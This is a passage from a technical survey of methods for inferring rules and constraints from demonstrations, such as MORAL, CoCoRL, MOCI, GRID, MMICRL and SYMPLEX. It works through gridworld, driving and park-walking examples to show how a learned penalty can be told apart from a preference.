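The methods so far learn from agents that pursue a goal while following a rule. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses people who set the goal aside. His test is a search-and-rescue grid representing a burning warehouse. The agent earns its known reward $r_0$ by spending time on one tile, where it might be fighting the fire. Lost workers wander the building, and the agent can rescue them by moving onto their cells within 100 steps, but the known reward doesn't depend on the workers. In ten human demonstrations, people mostly went to the workers and neglected the tile.

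Peschl learns a second reward $f$ from these demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A classifier tries to distinguish the demonstrators' moves from the agent's, using

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

as the probability that a move came from a demonstrator. Training the classifier raises $f$ on moves that are typical of the demonstrators. At the same time, the agent learns to maximise

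$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \lambda\big(f(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, r_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the norm reward against the goal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent both rescued workers and spent time on the tile. Because the demonstrators ignored the tile, the norm reward did not have to be disentangled from the goal. Few real recordings are so convenient, and Peschl had to choose $\lambda$ by hand.

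Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn the weights from pairwise choices instead. MORAL first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations and can add a known reward for the goal. It then trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards and periodically shows a person two of the agent's paths. If $\mathbf r(\xi)$ lists the total of each reward along a path and $w$ lists the weights, the model of the person's choice is

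$$P(\xi_i \succ \xi_j \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \mathbf r(\xi_i)}}{e^{w \cdot \mathbf r(\xi_i)} + e^{w \cdot \mathbf r(\xi_j)}}$$

MORAL updates a probability distribution over the weights after each answer. It selects pairs of paths where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights, and trains the agent on the average of the weights that are still plausible.

The Emergency grid is a 6-by-6 version of the warehouse, with six people to save in 75 steps and a reward of 0.1 for each step at a fire extinguisher. The norm reward came from 50 demonstrations by a simulated agent that only saved people. A program answered the queries, preferring the path that saved more people and breaking ties in favour of more time at the extinguisher. After 25 answers, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.08 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learns a single reward from pairwise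 choices alone saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.32 steps there, even after 1,000 answers. The extra answers were meant to compensate for the demonstrations and goal reward that only MORAL received, so the comparison mostly shows how useful those inputs are.

The Delivery grid has 16 by 16 cells, and the agent has a limit of 50 steps. The grid contains 12 delivery points, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break when the agent steps on them. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and the other from an agent that cleaned tiles. Both agents avoided the vases. The experimenters chose target ratios between deliveries, helping and cleaning, and gave 25 answers for each ratio. Most trained agents came close to the target ratio.

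To test the system against bad instructions, Peschl and colleagues left out the delivery reward and always preferred the path that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Both learned rewards favoured avoiding vases, and MORAL does not allow negative weights, so no combination of the two could reward breaking them. Avoiding vases looked like a rule that no instruction could override only while the delivery reward was left out. When it was included, giving it more weight led to more broken vases, so the system was accepting broken vases in exchange for deliveries.

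MORAL was sensitive to inconsistent answers. Replacing 10% of 50 answers with random ones sharply increased the deviation from the target ratios. All the answers in these experiments came from a program, which is likely to be more consistent than a person. Peschl and colleagues also found that an agent retrained on the learned rewards performed worse. They think this suggests that the rewards depend on the states the original agent visited, which is a drawback if the norm is meant to apply to other tasks.

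### Whether a price is still a rule

A learned penalty can reasonably be called another preference, since a penalty and a dislike of the same size lead to the same choices. Both also apply in a different park, so a penalty is not a rule just because it carries over to a new task. Glazier and colleagues' calculation would be the same if their penalised cells were merely unpleasant.

The argument for calling a penalty a rule is based on how people treat exceptions. A driver who speeds to a hospital but keeps to the limit the next day still recognises the limit. A high penalty for speeding can describe this behaviour, while an absolute ban cannot. Storing the penalty separately from task preferences also lets a designer suspend it for an ambulance or change it when the law changes. On this view, a penalty is a rule because of where it came from and who can change it, and neither can be worked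 out from the penalty itself.

Suspending the rule would be the most informative test. Suppose the noisy walker crosses the lawn on 25% of walks, and the park then opens the lawn to everyone for a month. If the whole penalty of 3.10 came from the rule, crossings should rise to 88%. If it all came from a dislike of grass, they should stay at 25%. If dislike accounted for 1 and the rule for the other 2.10, they should rise to 73%. The size of the increase therefore indicates how much each contributes. None of the experiments above included observations of a demonstrator after a rule was lifted.

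Removing the warden while leaving the rule in force would be less conclusive. A walker who feared only the fine would cross more often, but one who respects the park's authority would behave like one who dislikes grass. Laying boards over the lawn would help separate these two, because it would remove the unpleasant surface while a rule against entering the lawn would still apply.

Offering larger gains for breaking a rule can show that no gain is enough to justify breaking it. The answers in the Emergency grid rank saving one more person above any amount of time at the extinguisher, but MORAL has to represent this priority with finite weights. If the weights make a person worth 100 steps at the extinguisher, the agent will appear to follow the priority perfectly in a 75-step episode. In a 500-step episode, it would leave someone behind whenever doing so gained more than 100 steps at the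 extinguisher.

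## Comparing several tasks or several agents

A rule should still hold when the task changes, so an observer can look for rules by comparing tasks. On the original errand, a ban on the lawn or on either pavement cell beside it would explain why the walker in the park takes the detour. Suppose the same walker also runs two short errands, one from the start to a bench on the pavement cell just before the lawn, and one from the goal back to a fountain on the pavement cell just after it. The walker steps on both pavement cells, so only the lawn can be off limits. Another errand, from the bench to the fountain, takes 2 steps over the lawn or 8 steps round it. A perfect optimiser who goes round must face a penalty of more than 6 for crossing, whereas the detour on the original errand implied only a penalty of more than 2.

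Watching one person run more errands doesn't show whether the penalty on grass comes from a rule or a dislike of grass, because either would affect every errand. An observer can separate the two by comparing different people, but only by assuming that they share the same rules and have different tastes.

### One rule across known tasks

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) poses the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks. For example, a self-driving car has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The method samples paths that would have served the demonstrator better than the demonstrated one and treats each as unsafe. It then uses integer programming to find a set of unsafe states that fits both the sampled paths and the safe demonstrations.

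Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that such sampling is hard when the state has many variables, and use reinforcement learning instead. They have in mind a household robot that should not break plates, whether its task is to make a sandwich or to clear the table. For each of $K$ tasks, their method receives the reward $r_k$ and demonstrations by an expert policy $\pi_E^k$. It looks for a single cost $c$ that solves

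$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\; \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K>0}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\, r_k-\lambda_k c) - J(\pi_k,\, r_k-\lambda_k c)\Big]$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is again the expected total of $f$ under $\pi$. With one task, this is the nested problem that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified. The method alternates between two steps. It trains one agent per task to earn as much as possible under the current cost, then picks the cost that best separates all these agents from all the experts. Any cost that would put one of the experts over the limit is ruled out from the start, much as the errands to the bench and the fountain ruled out a ban on pavement.

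With a single task, the same procedure tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, as Scobee and Sastry's search would without its restriction to simple bans. Such a constraint does no harm on the original task but may block the next one.

Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as one violation. The demonstrations covered ten tasks, each leading from the left side of the maze to a cell in the right-hand column. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs, or taking the highest output for each cell, did not recover the maze either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, and the robots trained with it matched the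 experts in reward and violations.

Analysing each errand in the park separately can fail much as the separate networks did. Given only the original errand, a method may forbid all three cells on the direct route, and given only the errand to the bench, it may forbid every cell beyond the bench. Combining the two sets of bans afterwards keeps the mistakes of both, whereas a joint search excludes any ban on a cell that some errand uses.

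Kim and colleagues also prove that agents trained on new tasks under the learned constraint will, on average, be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward, provided the new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many observed tasks. The learned constraint may still differ from the true one. Exact recovery would take as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, each exactly at the constraint's limit, and Kim and colleagues consider it the wrong aim for realistic problems. That view is reasonable if the goal is a safe robot, but the guarantee is less useful for finding out which rule the experts follow.

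### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can still learn something about the rules from the fact that every demonstrator kept them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers demonstrators who have different, unknown rewards but face the same limits on expected cost. Let $\phi(\pi)$ list the expected discounted totals of some known features under policy $\pi$. Each rule has the form $w_j \cdot \phi(\pi) \le b_j$, where the observer knows neither the weights $w_j$ nor the limit $b_j$.

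Suppose policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both keep every rule. Someone who tosses a biased coin at the start of each episode, and follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, has the averages $\alpha\,\phi(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(\pi_2)$. The cost of this mixture is

$$\alpha\, w_j\cdot\phi(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha)\, w_j\cdot\phi(\pi_2) \;\le\; \alpha\, b_j + (1-\alpha)\, b_j \;=\; b_j$$

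so the mixture keeps every rule as well. The argument works for any weights and limits, which is why the observer doesn't have to know them.

Suppose a larger park has a lawn and a flower bed, and the features count the weekly crossings of each. One visitor never crosses the lawn and crosses the flower bed twice a week, which gives the pair (0, 2). Another has the pair (2, 0). If both keep the rules, a visitor with the pair (1, 1) must be keeping them too. We can't tell from these two visitors whether (2, 2) is allowed. A limit of two crossings a week in total would allow both visitors but forbid (2, 2), while a limit of two on each kind of crossing would allow (2, 2) as well. An observer who knew that the park limits each kind separately could therefore conclude that (2, 2) is safe.

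The argument also does not prove that (0, 0) is safe. It would be safe if both features counted things that can only do damage, but a feature might instead count something that a rule requires, such as stops at a red light. Lindner and colleagues don't assume that they know which kind of feature they have, so with these two visitors the proven set is only the line from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

The argument also depends on the rules being limits on averages. A rule that let each visitor use the lawn or the flower bed, but not both, would permit (0, 2) and (2, 0) but forbid (1, 1), which means crossing each once a week.

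With more demonstrations, the proven set becomes the convex hull of their feature averages, which is the set of all mixtures of those averages. Lindner and colleagues show that nobody can safely enlarge it without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull there are rules that fit all the demonstrations and forbid that policy. Their method, CoCoRL, computes the hull, writes its faces as linear limits, and looks for the best policy for a new task within those limits.

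Some policies outside the hull can be proven unsafe if the demonstrators are perfect optimisers and their rewards are weighted sums of the features. Suppose one visitor never crosses the lawn, another crosses twice a week, and neither is indifferent between these two habits. The second visitor must prefer two crossings to none, and with a weighted-sum reward would like three even more. Since this visitor stops at two, three must be forbidden. The conclusion fails if the visitor works only two days a week and gains nothing from a third crossing. The inferred rule then comes from assuming that the reward keeps rising with each crossing, much as it came from an incomplete nominal reward for single tasks.

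### Shared limits and shared penalties

Lindner and colleagues prove that a common rule cannot always be represented as one penalty added to every demonstrator's reward, even when the observer knows all the rewards. In their example, the rules force an agent to choose each of two actions exactly half the time. For a task that values both actions equally, the penalty must be the same for both. For a task that values one action 1 more than the other, that penalty leaves the gap in place, so the agent would always choose the better action.

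The noisy walker with a budget of one crossing in four had the same problem, because the rule acted like a penalty of 3.10 before the building work and about 6.10 after it. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own multiplier $\lambda_k$. If the fitted multiplier is the same on every task, the agent probably faces a fixed price or dislikes crossing, whereas a multiplier that grows with the gain from crossing suggests a budget.

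Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. CoCoRL's policies were always safe, and they approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning produced safe policies. One of them received the demonstrators' true rewards and only had to learn a shared penalty, but the proof above suggests this may have been impossible.

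They also tested CoCoRL at a simulated road intersection. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances where they conflicted with its goal. With fewer demonstrations, CoCoRL's optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, so the car waited in front of the intersection instead.

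Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support this. When the environment stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as a baseline that picked the best demonstrated policy for each new task. When the randomness of the grid changed, CoCoRL did better, because the copied policies broke the limits. At the intersection, where the features describe driving more coarsely, it also found useful policies for driving straight on, which nobody had demonstrated. CoCoRL's guarantee still requires many demonstrations. For a safe region with ten corners, it takes about 1,060 perfectly optimal ones to bring the bound on the chance of missing the best safe policy below 5%.

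### Several people with different tastes

Kim and colleagues need the rewards, and CoCoRL never estimates them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, a method that infers both the shared rules and each group's preferences. It assumes that the demonstrators belong to $K$ types. Type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population and weighs the features of a path by $w_k$, while all types obey the same set $C$ of forbidden states. The probability of a path is then a mixture of maximum entropy models:

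$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

Nobody tells the method which type produced which path. It repeats four steps:

1. For each path, compute the probability that each type produced it, given the current estimates.
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
3. Adjust each type's weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, counting each path in proportion to the probability that it belongs to that type.
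4. Among the states that no demonstrator visited, forbid the one that most increases the likelihood of all the paths together, and continue until the increase falls below a threshold.

The last step is Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, with several learned rewards in place of one assumed reward. This can prevent some of the errors that an incomplete reward causes. Suppose one walker always takes the upper path to pass the coffee stall, and another, who doesn't drink coffee, cuts across the lawn. MOCI can attribute the first walker's detours to taste if the features include the stall, and the second walker's crossing rules out a ban on walking across the lawn. If neither walker crossed, though, either a shared liking for coffee or a ban could still explain their routes.

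The researchers tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Its input was 20 demonstrations, shuffled and unlabelled, ten from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. Both agents had to reach the same goal, and neither could enter the water. MOCI recovered the two preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also wrongly marked as forbidden several ordinary cells that neither agent had visited. These errors became rarer with more demonstrations, and slightly more common when the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells while the number of demonstrations stayed at 20.

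The water was an easy case because the agents' weights on it were also negative. If both agents had disliked it strongly enough, they would have stayed out without any ban. When a method learns weights and bans from the same paths, the threshold partly determines whether weights or bans explain the avoidance. The paper warns that if the threshold is too low, MOCI will treat a cell the agents merely disliked as a wall.

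On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, compared with 0.25 for a version of maximum likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The advantage does not seem to come from distinguishing the two types. With $K = 1$, which gives everybody the same weights, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, compared with 0.0233 for $K = 2$, and this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the second type made each path only about 3% more probable. Learning the preferences instead of assuming them may have mattered more than separating the two types, at least on a grid this small.

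MOCI needs the number of types in advance. It also treats every rule as a hard constraint, so if one walker strays onto the lawn even once, MOCI removes the lawn from the candidate rules for everyone.

### A shared part and an individual part

Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, divide the reward instead of looking for forbidden states. They describe pedestrians with different destinations who all respect the signal at a crossing, and people in a building who all walk round a slippery patch of floor. Their method, General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID), writes the reward of agent $p$ as

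$$\hat R^{(p)}(s,a) = R_g(s,a) + R_s(s,a,\omega^{(p)})$$

where $R_g$ is the general part, common to all agents, and $R_s$ is the specific part, which depends on a short vector $\omega^{(p)}$ that represents the agent.

GRID is trained on states, actions and the reward $R^{(p)}$ that each agent received, so it does not infer rewards from behaviour. Chang and colleagues assume that the reward comes from the simulator or from an earlier round of inverse reinforcement learning. Any ambiguity in inferring the reward therefore arises before GRID begins, and any errors in an inferred reward pass into both parts. Chang and colleagues suggest learning the two parts directly from behaviour as future work.

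Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{\big(\hat R^{(p)} - R^{(p)}\big)^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \lambda_1\underbrace{\frac{e^{R_g}}{e^{R_g}+e^{R_s}}}_{\text{emphasis}} \;+\; \lambda_2\underbrace{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\hat\omega^{(p)}_i-\omega^{(p)}_i\big)^2}_{\text{embedding}}$$

The reconstruction loss makes the two parts add up to the agent's reward. The emphasis loss favours solutions in which the general part is larger than the specific part. For the embedding loss, another network predicts the agent's vector, of length $d$, from the state, the action and the predicted reward, which encourages the specific part to contain information about which agent is acting. The experiments use $\lambda_1 = 0.05$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

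The reconstruction loss alone cannot determine the split because, as Chang and colleagues note, adding a constant $c$ to the general part and subtracting it from every specific part leaves all the totals unchanged. The emphasis loss favours a positive constant, since its fraction grows as the general part rises above the specific one. If someone then trains an agent on the general part alone, a positive constant favours long episodes, as on walks that stop at the goal, and a negative one can reward the agent for crashing early.

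To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues rescale the general part to run from −1 to 1 before training. This fixes the constant by convention, but it can also introduce an offset. For example, if the true shared reward ran from −0.5 for a collision to 1 for full speed, linear rescaling would turn a reward of 0 into −1/3.

Any function of the state and action, not just a constant, can move between the general and specific parts without changing their sum. In their simplest test, three agents have the rewards $\cos x + x$, $\cos x$ and $\cos x - x$. The intended general part is $\cos x$, with specific parts $x$, 0 and $-x$. But a general part of $\cos x + x$, with specific parts 0, $-x$ and $-2x$, gives exactly the same three rewards.

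GRID found roughly the intended split, with an offset, because of how Chang and colleagues built it. They gave the general network layers of 1,024 units and the specific network layers of only 4, which makes it hard for the specific part to represent a wave. When they enlarged the specific network to 1,024 units and removed the emphasis loss, the general part was zero everywhere and the specific part reproduced each agent's whole reward. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the large network, the general part captured some of the wave and the specific part captured the rest. All these versions used the same data, so the splits differed because of the network size and the emphasis loss. The researchers report this test only for the cosine task, where they could check the answer against a known formula.

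### Lava, lanes and speed

Chang and colleagues placed three agents in an 8-by-8 world in Craftax, a simplified version of Minecraft. One agent collected wood, one stone and one diamonds, and all three lost reward for stepping on lava. The data were 2,000 recorded trajectories, 500 from each of four stages of the agents' training, so they included early mistakes as well as skilled play. In maps of the learned rewards, lava appears as a penalty in the general part, and each material appears only in the specific part for the agent that collects it. The evidence consists of these maps, without a numerical score.

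Beginners' mistakes are useful here because they show what reward a player gets for stepping on lava. Skilled players never touch it, so a record of their play would not show this. Someone observing law-abiding people usually sees no violations, and does not see the people's rewards either.

The second environment, Highway-Env, simulates a four-lane motorway. Each of three agents received a reward of up to 1.0 for high speed, a penalty of 0.5 for a collision, and a reward of 0.1 for driving in its preferred lane. The preferred lanes were 0, 1 and 2, one for each agent. GRID's general part rose with speed and fell at collisions, while its specific parts captured the lane preferences.

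Chang and colleagues then trained a driver on the general part alone and compared it with two methods that learn from the recorded driving, behavioural cloning (which copies the recorded actions) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They later retrained each driver to prefer lane 3, with no reward for speed or safety, to see how much of its general skill survived. Two other drivers had access to the true rewards. One had learned to prefer lane 0 before retraining, and the other learned to prefer lane 3 from scratch. The table gives averages over 50 seeds. Reward means the true shared reward for speed and safety, and time in lane 3 is a share of the longest possible episode.

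| Driver | Reward before retraining | Steps before retraining | Reward after | Steps after | Time in lane 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 37.9 | 35% |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.8 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 32.0 | 27% |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 28.8 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 19% |
| True rewards, lane 0 first | – | – | 34.0 | 34.9 | 30% |
| True rewards, lane 3 from scratch | – | – | 22.1 | 23.7 | 23% |

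The GRID driver also survived longer than the agents it had learned from, which lasted 33.0 steps on average. It used the four lanes almost equally, whereas both imitators spent more than 36% of their time in lane 1, the middle of the three preferred lanes. The imitators had averaged the agents' conflicting preferences into one that few of the agents had.

The comparison with the imitators is uneven because GRID learned from the agents' rewards, while the imitators learned only from the agents' actions. A fairer comparison is with the driver that had used the true rewards to learn the wrong lane. After retraining, its reward and time in lane 3 were close enough to GRID's that the differences could be due to chance. Much of GRID's lead over the imitators may therefore come from access to rewards, and less from separating the shared part from the individual part.

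### People who keep different rules

MOCI and the multi-task methods assume that all agents follow the same rules. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces MMICRL, a method that gives all agents the same known reward and attributes differences in their behaviour to different constraints. Lorries, for instance, should keep a longer distance from the vehicle in front than cars do, so a single constraint learned from both would suit neither.

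MMICRL begins by sorting the trajectories into a number of types chosen by the user. It estimates how often each type visits each state-action pair (the type's occupancy measure) and assigns each trajectory to the type under which it is most probable. Qiao and colleagues justify this with the theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The method classifies whole trajectories because single moves would be unreliable evidence, since a lorry and a car often do the same thing for a while. It then learns a separate feasibility function for each type, using the same gradient as Anwar and colleagues, and trains an agent under each. An extra training term rewards each agent for resembling its own type and differing from the others. MMICRL then repeats the sorting with the improved agents.

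In 7-by-7 grids with two or three types of agent, methods that did not sort the trajectories recovered only one type of constraint, while MMICRL recovered all of them. Qiao and colleagues also tested pairs of simulated robots, one moving forwards and the other backwards, with opposite limits on where they could go. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each robot broke its own limit.

| Pair of robots | One constraint for both | MMICRL |
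|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

MMICRL did better overall, but its robots still broke their limits often in the last two tasks, and the rates varied widely between the three training runs. When the experimenters deliberately mislabelled 20% of the trajectories in the first round, MMICRL corrected them in later rounds. In a preliminary test on German motorway recordings, it distinguished cars that kept at least 20 metres from the vehicle in front from cars that kept at least 40.

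A driver who keeps a 40-metre gap may be obeying a stricter rule or may be more cautious. MMICRL infers a stricter constraint in either case because it does not allow for differences in preference. Suppose one walker in the park always crosses the lawn and another always goes round it. MMICRL would infer that only the second is banned from crossing. MOCI would infer that there is no ban, because the first walker crossed, and that the second dislikes grass. Both explanations fit the walks perfectly. An observer needs further information to choose between them, such as whether the first walker is a gardener with permission to cross.

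### When a shared preference looks like a rule

The Highway-Env test also shows how an observer can go wrong by treating everything people share as a rule. GRID's general part includes the reward for speed, which is up to twice the size of the penalty for a collision. An observer who read the general part as a list of norms would wrongly conclude that drivers are required to go fast. All three drivers wanted to go fast, but no rule required it, and real traffic rules mostly restrict speed. Chang and colleagues describe the general part as capturing competence, safety and norms together, which is accurate and suits their aim of training a capable driver.

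Many other things people have in common are not rules either. Almost everyone in the park prefers a shorter walk, and almost everyone on a hot beach wants ice cream. People walk round the slippery patch of floor out of prudence, and would do the same if they were alone in the building. Even the shared penalty for collisions could reflect only each driver's wish to stay alive.

The shared part also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a fourth driver joins who doesn't care about speed, and the observer requires the individual parts to average zero. The shared weight on speed then falls from 1 to 0.75. The three fast drivers now each have an individual liking for speed of 0.25, and the newcomer has an individual aversion of 0.75, although no rule or taste has changed.

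Rules that apply to only some people cause the opposite mistake. If the park bans dogs from the lawn, dog owners walk around it and everyone else walks across. A method that splits rewards into shared and individual parts would put the owners' avoidance into their individual parts, as if they disliked grass. MOCI would reject the ban because other visitors cross the lawn. MMICRL could find the ban, but would also infer a ban from a real dislike of grass. Bus lanes and lower speed limits for lorries raise the same problem.

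Comparing the same people in several places gives better evidence, because people keep their tastes when they move between parks, while each park's rules apply only there. Suppose two walkers, whose choices are partly random, use two parks with the same layout. One park has a sign that acts like a penalty of 2.10 for crossing the lawn, and the other has no sign. One walker's dislike of grass acts like a penalty of 1 on the same scale, and the other walker is indifferent to grass.

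| Share of walks across the lawn | Park with the sign | Park without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Walker who dislikes grass | 25% | 73% |
| Walker who is indifferent | 48% | 88% |

For both walkers, the odds of crossing are about 8.2 times as high without the sign. In both parks, they are about 2.7 times as high for the indifferent walker. An observer can therefore attribute a log-odds difference of 2.10 to the park and a difference of 1 to the walkers' tastes, without assuming that either walker is neutral about grass. If the two lawns differ in some other way, such as one being wetter, the 2.10 will include that too. If every park in the country has the same sign, an observer cannot distinguish the rule from a dislike everybody shares by comparing parks.

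## Inferring rules as explicit statements

Comparing two parks can show that a sign in one acts like a penalty of 2.10 for crossing the lawn, but not what the sign prohibits. It might ban everyone, only people with dogs, or everyone on Sundays. To choose between these, an observer has to infer the rule as a readable statement, such as "never enter X while Y".

Restricting rules to explicit statements greatly reduces the number of candidates. A park with 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, or about $10^{30}$. If the observer distinguishes ten kinds of place and ten conditions, there are only 110 statements of the form "never enter X" or "never enter X while Y". The observer can also favour short statements, choosing "never enter grass" over a list of twelve forbidden cells that fits the same walks.

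An inferred rule needs a condition when it applies only some of the time. Suppose the noisy walker makes one trip a day, crosses the grass on 88% of weekdays and Saturdays, and must keep off it on Sundays. The walker then crosses on about 75% of all trips. Scobee and Sastry's search would reject a ban on the grass because the walker crosses it on other days. A method that infers a penalty and ignores the day would estimate the penalty at about 0.87 and wrongly predict crossings on 75% of Sundays. The rule "Never enter grass on Sundays" fits every trip.

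### Listing the plans that nobody used

One way to find such statements does not require a reward function. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, assume that all agents share a library of plans that breaks each task into smaller ones. Flying somewhere, for example, means buying a ticket, going to the airport and taking the flight. A plan recogniser infers an agent's task from its actions, much as a parser recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence from its words. A planner then lists the other ways of doing the same task from the same starting point.

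Each candidate norm is an obligation or a prohibition that applies during a certain task, such as "when travelling, do not pass through London". The method updates the candidates after every recorded run:

- It removes prohibitions on anything the agent did.
- It adds a possible prohibition on anything that another plan would have involved and the agent avoided, unless some agent has already done it.
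- It begins with every possible obligation and keeps only those that agents have met every time.

The recogniser infers from the detour in the park that the walker wanted to reach the goal. The only other sensible plan is the direct route. The table groups this walk with the two short errands described earlier, one to the bench just before the lawn and the other from the goal back to the fountain just after the lawn, as examples of one task, travelling.

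| Walks seen so far | Possibly forbidden | Possibly compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Detour from start to goal | The lawn and the pavement on either side | The start, the goal and the whole upper row |
| Also start to bench | The lawn and the pavement after it | The start |
| Also goal to fountain | The lawn | Nothing |

If the observer had treated each errand as a separate task, it could not have used the last two to rule out anything about the first. The context of a norm therefore affects how much evidence the observer can pool.

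In this version, one crossing permanently removes the ban on crossing the lawn. Oren and Meneguzzi also describe a version that tolerates some violations. It keeps a prohibition if the ratio of times agents avoided the act to times they did it passes a threshold. Nine detours and one crossing give a ratio of 9, which passes a threshold of 5. However, the published pseudocode never counts anything against an obligation, so a single crossing is enough to make crossing the lawn a possible obligation. That obligation contradicts the ban, and because the method discards contradictory pairs of norms, it would discard both. To work as intended, the method would also have to count the nine detours against an obligation to cross.

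Neither version accounts for how efficient each plan is. A perfect optimiser who is free to cross the lawn never takes the detour, so the method would list the upper row as possibly forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in efficiency can produce false prohibitions. They also note that when bans block every route to a place, the method will treat the place itself as forbidden. They consider this harmless, since law-abiding agents can't get there, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know the actual rule.

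The only test they mention is unpublished. It used a simulated road network and left out the contexts. When all drivers complied, the method found the prohibited and obligatory places and manoeuvres, but it also produced many false obligations when there were few runs.

### From forbidden moves to logical rules

A nominal reward helps with the problem of costs, because it shows which alternatives would have been attractive. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, combine constraint inference with inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that cover a set of positive examples and exclude a set of negative ones. The inputs are a nominal reward, recorded trajectories, some background knowledge and a description of the form that rules may take. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration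 for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, illustrates one round of the method:

1. Find the best policy for the nominal reward under the current rules.
2. Compare this policy with the recorded trajectories and infer a forbidden move.
3. Convert the forbidden moves and the recorded ones into positive and negative examples.
4. Search for logical rules that fit the examples.
5. Translate the rules back into forbidden moves, remove those moves from the agent's options and begin another round.

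In the park, the policy first sends the agent along the direct route. If step 2 forbids the move onto the lawn, step 4 can generalise this to "never move onto grass", because every move in the recorded detour leads onto pavement. If step 2 instead forbids the first move onto pavement, any rule about the type of ground that covers that move would also forbid the detour. A vocabulary of ground types therefore makes it possible to single out the lawn. The earlier methods could do this only if the observer supplied grass as a candidate.

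Baert and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on simulated road junctions with traffic lights or priority to the right. They report that it produced a compact logic program representing the constraints in each setting. A reinforcement learning agent given the program trained faster and avoided breaking the norms even while exploring. The program only protects against violations of the rules it contains. The method also can't represent a rule that gives way to a more important one, because it removes forbidden moves altogether.

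*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) addresses this limitation. The SYMPLEX system also takes expert trajectories and a nominal decision process, and produces a logic program. In each round, a neural network learns a policy, and the system finds a move that this policy ranks highest but no expert made. A rule learner called ACUITY then generalises from such moves to a rule. SYMPLEX subtracts a penalty from the reward for making moves that the rule covers, rather than removing those moves, and newer rules carry larger penalties.

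In a traffic simulation, SYMPLEX learned that a move is invalid if it leads off the road, or if it enters a junction while the light is red. Deane and Ray then supplied trajectories from a larger road grid in which a pothole blocked the way. The experts left the road, drove round the pothole and returned. SYMPLEX added a rule that, just before the pothole, any move except the one that avoids it is invalid. Breaking this rule carried a higher penalty than leaving the road, so the car drove round the pothole. A car that was never allowed to leave the road could not get past.

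The published account is a single case study without numerical results. The exception also doesn't appear in the first rule, which is still "stay on the road". The two rules therefore conflict at the pothole, and a reader of the program has to check the penalties to see which takes priority. Those penalties depend on the order in which SYMPLEX learns the rules. If it had learned the pothole rule first, the road rule would have received the larger penalty. However, ACUITY lets a person reject a proposed rule or supply an informative example, which could produce "stay on the road unless there is a pothole ahead" from the start.

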